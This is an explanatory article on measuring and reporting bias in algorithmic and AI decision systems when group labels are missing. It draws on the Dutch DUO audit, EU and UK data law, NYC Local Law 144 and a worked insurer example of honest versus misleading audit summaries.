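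Airbnb reported that in 2021 guests in the United States whom labellers perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as White. Attempts by guests perceived as Black therefore failed about 1.5 times as often (8.6 percent against 5.9 percent).

Altered and mistaken labels probably shrink the measured gap, for the same reason that imputed ones do. If 5 percent of the labels in each perceived group were wrong, and the mistakes were unrelated to bookings, a true gap of 3.0 points would appear as 2.7. The system is suited to measuring discrimination by people who look at photos, but would be poorly suited to auditing a model that doesn't use them.

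### The Dutch student-finance audit

The Netherlands has one of the best-documented audits based on linked labels. The student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple algorithm to score the risk that students were lying about their address. Students got a higher score if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. Officials chose students for home visits partly on the basis of this score. According to DataGuidance, the country's data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, and that DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

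Journalists noticed that the accused students often had a migration background, but DUO did not record it. A minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the consultancy PwC had used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood as a proxy. PwC concluded that the process was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that neutral-looking rules put one group at a disadvantage. The government apologised in March 2024.

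DUO then asked Statistics Netherlands to link its own data on migration background to DUO's records of the checks, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, analysed the resulting figures for each step of the process. DUO received only aggregates, for five of the years between 2014 and 2022. The statistics office rounded every group to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than 10 people. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) gives the main results for students with a non-European migration background:

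- The algorithm was twice as likely to label them "high risk" as students of Dutch descent.
- Officials selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students.
- Even within the low-risk group, officials selected them 1.8 times as often.

If officials had chosen students for home visits solely by the algorithm's high-risk label, the ratio for those visits could not have been much above two. The algorithm's finer scores may explain some of the rest, but human selection probably added a great deal that an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed.

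According to the education ministry's note, *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024), the linked results were not directly comparable with PwC's but gave the impression of an even stronger bias. One would expect a neighbourhood average to understate the bias, as in the earlier example of the two districts.

Statistics Netherlands said the linked figures could not be used to tell whether officials were prejudiced, because the cause could also lie in work instructions, such as one to skip student housing. The label covers only people who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was, so it counts the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch.

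The audit also compared how often DUO suspected students, but did not measure how often DUO was wrong. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, note that of the 298,882 students in the two years they studied, the correct answer was known only for the 3,179 whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand. Even those answers are doubtful, because DUO could withdraw a grant after a few talks with neighbours, and it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought.

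This audit led the government to announce €61 million in compensation. In June 2026 the government was still updating the Dutch senate on its revision of the old decisions (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

### What European and British law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Age, sex, income and education are not on the list, so an EU auditor can study socioeconomic status under the ordinary data protection rules.

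Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception allowing providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk and only when strictly necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a. The new article, in effect since 27 July 2026, also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems that are not high-risk.

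The conditions are strict. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use the data only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- it limits reuse technically and applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes
- it controls and documents who has access
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
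- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary

Two of these conditions can hinder good auditing. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the labels it collects to an outside auditor. Dutch-style linkage avoids this problem because the labels never leave the statistics office. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat an audit when the model changes, so organisations should at least keep the counts for each group.

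In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit this permission to cases where the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious", as Mondaq reports. The final text is broader and covers possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. For the newly added organisations and systems, Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so for now European organisations may check for ethnic bias but have little obligation to do so. A separate omnibus on data and privacy law was still before lawmakers in July 2026, so the GDPR rules could change as well.

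The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent in order to monitor equality between groups. They can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has published guidance on using such data to assess AI systems for fairness. These laws allow organisations to hold the labels but don't require anyone to supply them.

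### Searching for badly served groups

An auditor with no labels at all can still look for groups of similar people whom the model serves badly. Holstege and colleagues tested this on DUO's algorithm, using a clustering method that works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the outcome varies most. Here the outcome was whether the algorithm had labelled a student high risk.
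3. Split that cluster in two by grouping students with similar characteristics.
4. Repeat until any further split would make a cluster smaller than a set minimum.
5. Test whether each cluster's rate differs from everyone else's, using students whom the method did not see while forming the clusters.

The researchers formed the clusters from 80 percent of the data, tested them on the other 20 percent and applied a Bonferroni correction. In simulations with no real difference, this combination prevented false alarms.

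The data recorded each student's type of education, age band and distance from their parents. Clustering 214,599 students from 2014 produced three groups. The last column is based on the statistics office's figures, which the clustering did not use.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
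| 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More vocational students, living nearer their parents | 50% | 41% |

The cluster most often labelled high risk also had the highest share of students with a non-European background. This is weak support for the method, although the researchers present it as support, because the method used the same three characteristics that DUO's algorithm used to calculate the score. It was therefore bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored highly, which someone could have learned by reading the scoring rules. The method would be more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read.

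Only the statistics office's figures connected the third cluster to migration background, and fewer than half of the students in it (41 percent) had a non-European one. The clusters capture only part of the disparity. If background made no difference within each cluster, the algorithm would have labelled about 28 percent of students with a non-European background high risk and 18 percent of the others, a ratio of about 1.5, but the linked audit found a ratio of about two. The clustering can also miss small groups entirely, because the smallest minimum cluster size the researchers tried was 5,000.

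People who know a system can also suggest groups to examine. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 90 percent defined groups by demographic characteristics such as sex, race or age, and 19 percent by socioeconomic ones. They also asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers who might be more likely to be harmed by three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system. The answers pointed to 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances. Interviews like these can help auditors choose which labels to collect, but they can't establish whether a disparity exists or how large it is.

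### Guarantees for every group above a minimum size

Another approach puts a limit on how badly the model could be treating any group of a certain size, whoever its members are. The worst case is that the group contains all the errors, so

highest possible error rate = overall error rate ÷ the group's share of all cases

up to a maximum of 100 percent. For group B in the invented audit, where the model made 66 errors in 1,000 requests, this gives the 33 percent calculated earlier.

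The limit is lower if the auditor assumes that errors depend only on information in the records. Suppose the 1,000 requests consist of 325 for surgery, where the model errs 12 percent of the time, and 675 for imaging, where it errs 4 percent. If the patient's group doesn't affect the error rate within either type of request, the worst case is a group that requests as much surgery as possible.

| Group's share of requests | Limit with no assumption | Limit if errors depend only on the type of request |
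|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 12% |
| 10% | 66% | 12% |

Researchers also use this idea in training. They minimise the average error over the worst-served share of cases rather than over everyone, so that no group of that size or larger can have a higher average error. Wang and colleagues warn that the "worst-off group" may then consist mainly of misclassified cases and outliers. In the invented audit, the worst-served 200 requests are the 66 errors plus any 134 others. Those patients may have nothing else in common, so training a model to fit them may not help any real community.

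The assumption behind the table's last column is also the main weakness of clustering. Both methods describe people by their recorded characteristics, so they can't detect a model that treats two groups differently when those characteristics are the same. Suppose each cluster is 80 percent group A, with an error rate of 5 percent, and 20 percent group B, with an error rate of 10 percent. Every cluster then has an error rate of 6 percent, so a clustering audit would find no difference between clusters despite the five-point gap between the groups.

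A label-free audit can therefore show that a model serves some people badly, and identify them by education, illness or type of request. That is enough to justify fixing the model for them or collecting labels in their cluster. It can't show that the model treats racial groups equally unless the overall error rate is very low. If a model errs on at most 1 percent of all cases, a group that makes up at least 20 percent of cases can't have an error rate above 5 percent, so its disparity with everyone else is within a tolerance of ±5 points. At an overall error rate of 6 percent, like that of Anterior's system, the gap could be as large as 30 points.

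## What an audit report should say when labels are missing

The people who decide whether to use a model, such as a hospital's buyer or a regulator, usually see only the auditor's written report. When most cases have no group label, the same figures can support either "no bias found" or "we can't tell", depending on what the auditor leaves out.

Suppose an insurer audits a year's 12,000 prior-authorization requests against nurses' decisions. Doctors submit the requests online or by fax. The online form has a field for the patient's race but accepts a refusal, and the fax form has no such field. The auditor found the patient's race in the notes attached to 400 of the faxes.

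| | Online | Fax | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Requests with a recorded race | 2,600 (65%) | 400 (5%) | 3,000 (25%) |
| Model's error rate, all requests | 4% | 8% | 6.7% |
| Errors, Black patients | 12 of 240 | 6 of 60 | 18 of 300 |
| Errors, White patients | 72 of 2,080 | 24 of 320 | 96 of 2,400 |

Complete-case analysis gives error rates of 6 percent for Black patients and 4 percent for White patients, a disparity of 2 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to +4.8). The result is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond the tolerance band of ±3 points that the insurer had set.

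### What to report and why

Race is recorded for 25 percent of requests overall, but for 65 percent of online requests and 5 percent of faxed ones. A reader who saw only the overall figure would not know that the audit mostly describes online requests, on which the model makes half as many errors as on faxed ones. The auditor should also count the gaps by cause, because different causes need different fixes. A race box on the fax form could fill many of the 7,600 gaps there, but it would not help with the 1,400 patients who declined to give their race online.

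Readers need the number of usable cases and errors in each group, because a rate can depend on very few people. Here, the 10 percent error rate for Black patients on faxed requests comes from six errors.

The auditor should print the interval next to the tolerance band and give the date on which the insurer chose the band. If the insurer had chosen ±5 points after seeing the results, the same interval would have fitted inside the band and the disparity would have counted as negligible. Selvaraj and colleagues also calculate an "evidence ratio", the width of the interval divided by the width of the band, which is 0.93 here. If the ratio were above 1, the interval would be too wide to fit inside the band, and the model could not pass whatever its measured disparity.

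The minimum detectable disparity is 4.7 points, more than the insurer will tolerate. The audit had only an even chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true disparity was three points.

An auditor can always calculate the error rate for people with no label, which can be a useful warning. The model erred on 7.4 percent of requests without a recorded race and 4.5 percent of those with one. The labelled requests were therefore easier for the model, so the complete-case figures probably understate both groups' error rates.

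The auditor should state the assumption about missing labels in words and test how much the results depend on it. Complete-case analysis assumes that, within each group, the model errs equally often on patients with and without labels. The auditor could instead assume this only among requests that arrived the same way, and weight the labelled requests to represent the unlabelled ones too. The disparity then rises to 2.7 points and the interval widens to between −3.5 and +8.8. Each labelled fax now counts as 20 requests, so one more error among the 60 labelled faxes from Black patients would raise that group's estimated error rate by 1.3 points. Weighting also assumes that the few faxes whose notes mention race are typical of the others, which may be wrong.

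A simple calculation shows how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the verdict. If a quarter of each group has a label, then

true disparity = 0.25 × gap among labelled patients + 0.75 × gap among unlabelled patients

The gap among people with labels is 2 points, so the true overall gap exceeds the three-point limit if the gap among people without labels is larger than about 3.3 points. Readers can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

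If the auditor used names or addresses to infer race, the report should show how well the proxy worked for each group, not just overall. It should also compare the disparity measured with the proxy to the disparity measured with recorded race on the same cases. A proxy can label most people correctly and still overstate a gap, as Xin and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters showed. In this example, most of the labelled requests were made online, so the auditor would also need to collect labels for some faxed requests to test the proxy on them.

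### A poor summary and a good one

An insurer could summarise this audit as follows without stating a single wrong number:

> We tested the model for racial bias on 12,000 requests. The difference in error rates between Black and White patients was not statistically significant (P = 0.10). The model treats patients fairly regardless of race.

The comparison used 2,700 requests, not 12,000, and the last sentence does not follow from the one before it. A better summary would be:

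> We can't yet tell whether the model makes more mistakes for Black patients than for White patients. It disagreed with a nurse on 18 of 300 requests from Black patients (6 percent) and 96 of 2,400 from White patients (4 percent), a difference of 2 points with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to +4.8. On 2 March, before we saw any results, we decided that a difference of more than 3 points would matter, but we had only an even chance of detecting a difference of that size. We know the race of 65 percent of patients whose doctors applied online, but only 5 percent of those whose doctors sent a fax, and the model makes mistakes twice as often on faxes. When we adjust for this, the difference is 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +8.8. By 30 June we will ask another 1,264 patients for their race. Until then, nurses will handle all faxed requests without the model.

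This version is much longer, but it would still fit on one page of a report, and a buyer could act on it.

### When the audit recommends a fix

Many audits also compare ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Tomar studied what such a report should disclose when labels are incomplete, using American Community Survey data to predict people's income, employment, public health insurance and whether they had recently moved. For each of these four tasks, an automated audit compared ordinary training with four methods meant to make the model fairer or more robust, then chose one by a fixed rule.

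As described earlier, hiding labels changed the chosen method in 37.3 percent of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with all labels present changed it in 53.8 percent. A reader who saw only the first figure might blame the missing labels for instability that the audit would have had anyway.

The rate also depended on which methods were in the comparison. With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2 percent of the time. But two of the methods rely on group labels, and without any they produced the same model as ordinary training. The audit then broke the tie alphabetically, and the study counted the new name as a changed recommendation. Treating identical models as one reduced the rate to 43.7 percent.

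Tomar proposes nine items for such a report:

| What the auditor reports | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every method the audit could have chosen | Mistaking a change in the list for a real effect |
| The rule for choosing, including any accuracy limit and tie-breaker | Reading a recommendation without knowing its basis |
| Which methods gave identical predictions | Treating a new name as a new model |
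| How often a rerun with all labels changes the result | Blaming missing labels for random variation |
| The share of labels available and the number of unknowns | Taking the availability of labels on trust |
| Whether some groups lose more labels than others | Assuming that gaps affect everyone alike |
| Gaps for combinations such as race and sex | Missing harm to a smaller group |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
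| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes | Treating a shifting result as stable |

The experiment shows why an audit report should include accuracy. One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates, narrowed the gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points. It also cut accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination. Reporting only the gap would have made the method look like an improvement.

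Tomar kept every label for measuring the results and choosing the winner, so the 37.3 percent figure does not measure the uncertainty of an audit without labels. Reruns on the same rows would also probably have changed fewer recommendations. The nine items are a useful addition to the ones above but can't replace them, since they include no confidence interval, tolerance band or check on a proxy. Tomar has not yet tested them with regulators or buyers.

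### Results that depend on the computer

An audit describes a model running in a particular way, and the company may later run it differently. *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026) kept the model, the records and the decision threshold fixed and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. None of the verdicts from its planned tests changed when only the arithmetic changed, but some verdicts changed under the less precise number formats that companies adopt to save money.

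In one case, a language model with 24 billion parameters used census records to classify people as employed or not. The precise version selected 45 percent of people, and the gap in selection rates between men and women was 5.7 points, which failed a five-point limit. The 8-bit version selected 54 percent, with a gap of 4.2 points, which passed. When the researchers made the 8-bit version select as many people as the precise one, the gap rose to 5.4 points and failed the limit, so the 8-bit format had not clearly made the model fairer.

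The researchers propose that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable configurations before scoring anyone. The report would then give the range of each result across those configurations, separately from the sampling interval. At a minimum, the auditor should name the configuration tested, and the company should repeat the audit if it switches to another.

### New York City's hiring law

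New York City has required published audits since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the rules. For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Under the common four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the law sets no pass mark.

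The employer must publish the number of people left out of the calculation because their race or sex is unknown. That is better than silence, but it leaves out how many of them the tool selected. In the rule's own worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people had an unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the ratio would be 0.51. If the employer also disclosed that the tool had selected 120 of the 250, no more than 130 rejected applicants could be missing from the Black group, and the lowest possible ratio would rise to 0.63. (Both figures hold the White selection rate fixed.)

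*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to the 116 audits the researchers could find. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of them, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Most published ratios were above 0.8. But where the audits gave the number of unknowns, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28 percent if they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants had no demographic data, and the researchers found no failing verdict from that firm. The paper recommends that auditors publish selection rates for people of unknown race or sex and bounds that allow for the missing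 data.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's size and selection rate. A group's share of the data is a poor test of whether it is too small to measure. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points. The rule's other worked example has 168 applicants and includes an impact ratio of 0.67 for a group of four women. If one more of the four had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. The rule does not require an uncertainty interval, which would show readers how imprecise such a ratio is.

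Employers may use test data if they have too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit." The rule does not define the phrase, and significance describes a result rather than a data set. A tool that treats everyone equally would rarely produce a significant difference, however much data the employer had. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of the test data was randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool.

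The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the state's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a firm that conducts bias audits, reports that the city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But the city declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

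Enforcement may be getting stricter. In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, more money and a new data-analysis division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But even strict enforcement would only make employers publish the required figures, because the law does not oblige them to act on a bad result.

### Medical guidelines and federal rules

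Medical researchers have more detailed guidance but less obligation to follow it. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers who use it should justify their sample size, report how much data is missing and how they handled it, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for key social and demographic groups. An author who followed it would avoid most of the faults in the poor summary above. The checklist has no item for a tolerance band, so a reader might still have to guess whether a wide interval matters.

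The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, concern the data sets behind medical AI. Under them, people who compile a data set should document which groups it includes, how they assigned people to categories, and what is missing and why. The recommendations also call for users of the data to identify the groups at risk in their own setting, test performance for those groups and plan for the remaining uncertainties. Of these standards, this one comes closest to the idea that an inconclusive result should come with a plan.

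American federal rules are looser. A 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as an input. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The regulation bans discrimination through any decision tool, but the duty to identify risky tools covers only those that use such traits. An insurer whose model uses postcodes instead of race could therefore conclude that it does not have to check the model.

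Another 2024 rule requires developers of certified health-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply, including how valid and fair the predictions were on test data. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement. Neither 2024 rule sets a minimum number of cases per group or requires reporting the recorded rate.

### Whether to use the model in the meantime

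After an inconclusive result, an organisation can deploy the model, deploy it with conditions, or wait. One argument for deploying it is that people must still decide the requests while the organisation waits, and their decisions may be biased too. In the Dutch student-finance audit, officials' choices probably added a great deal to the disparity. Selvaraj and colleagues also describe prior authorization as administrative and reversible, so a later decision can correct many mistakes.

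Requiring proof of equal treatment for every group would also block nearly any model. Suppose a model treats ten minority groups and the majority equally well, and the audit of each group has an 80 percent chance of confirming this. If the results were independent, all ten groups would pass about 11 percent of the time. Some groups are too small ever to pass. The insurer would need about 600 labelled requests from a group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the disparity is within ±3 points. For a group that makes 1 percent of the insurer's requests, collecting them would take five years with complete labels and 20 years at the current recorded rate. The insurer would probably have replaced the model long before then. The requirement would also tempt auditors to merge small groups, which can hide the disparities they are looking for.

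The case for waiting is that the company controls the data. If it is allowed to use a model after any inconclusive result, it has a reason not to ask about race, and a competitor that collected labels carefully would run a greater risk of a bad finding. Once the model is in use and saving money, the company has even less reason to look for bias. Patients carry the risk, and they can't tell that anything is wrong because each sees only a single delayed request. Some delays, such as a delay to a cancer scan, can cause irreversible harm.

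Each argument is right about a different kind of gap, so the default should depend on why the result is inconclusive. If a group is tiny, or the law forbids asking for the labels, as it generally does for American car lenders, the organisation should be able to go ahead with conditions. If it could have collected the labels and did not, it should have to wait or accept a short deadline. The invented insurer could have collected them. Black patients make roughly 1,570 requests a year, so with complete labels it would have 600 of their requests in under five months. It lacks the labels mainly because its fax form has no box for race. Under this rule, organisations would not benefit from failing to collect data, and they would not have to provide proof that nobody could supply.

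The possible harm also matters, and an auditor can express it as a number of people. A gap of 8.8 points, the top of the weighted interval, would mean about 138 extra errors a year for Black patients, or 12 a month. If nurses handled all the faxed requests, the model would process only online requests. The top of the interval for those is 4.4 points, which would mean one or two extra errors a month. This condition requires no race labels and protects every patient whose doctor faxes requests. If the errors could be fatal and no condition reduced the risk this much, the insurer should wait for the labels even if they were hard to get.

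### A dated plan

The plan should specify which labels the insurer will collect, how many, by what date, who is responsible, and what the insurer will do after each possible result. A promise to "continue monitoring" is not enough because it does not commit the insurer to anything.

As in the earlier follow-up examples, the insurer should concentrate on the patients the model failed, perhaps by asking all 664 unlabelled patients on whom it erred for their race, along with 600 chosen at random from the other 8,336. If everyone answered, the margin of error around the disparity would fall from about 6 points to 2. That would settle the question if the measured disparity were below one point or above five, but might not if it stayed near 2.7. Some people will refuse, so the insurer should set a minimum response rate in advance and report refusals separately for the two groups. It should also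 add a race question to the fax form now, so that next year's audit does not depend on phone calls.

The insurer should commit to the consequences before making the first call:

| Result on 30 June | Action |
|---|---|
| Disparity within ±3 points | Use the model for faxes too, and audit again in a year |
| Disparity beyond 3 points | Stop using the model until the insurer has fixed and retested it |
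| Still inconclusive | Keep nurses on faxes and repeat with labels from the new form by 31 December |
| Too few answers, or no new audit | Stop using the model on 1 July |

The last row matters most because without it an insurer could keep using the model by letting the deadline pass. If the December result is also inconclusive, someone other than the insurer, such as the state regulator, should decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

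The insurer should publish the new result beside the old one. Gerchick and colleagues found New York employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier figures. If the earlier page is gone, readers can't check whether a company kept the promise it made there.
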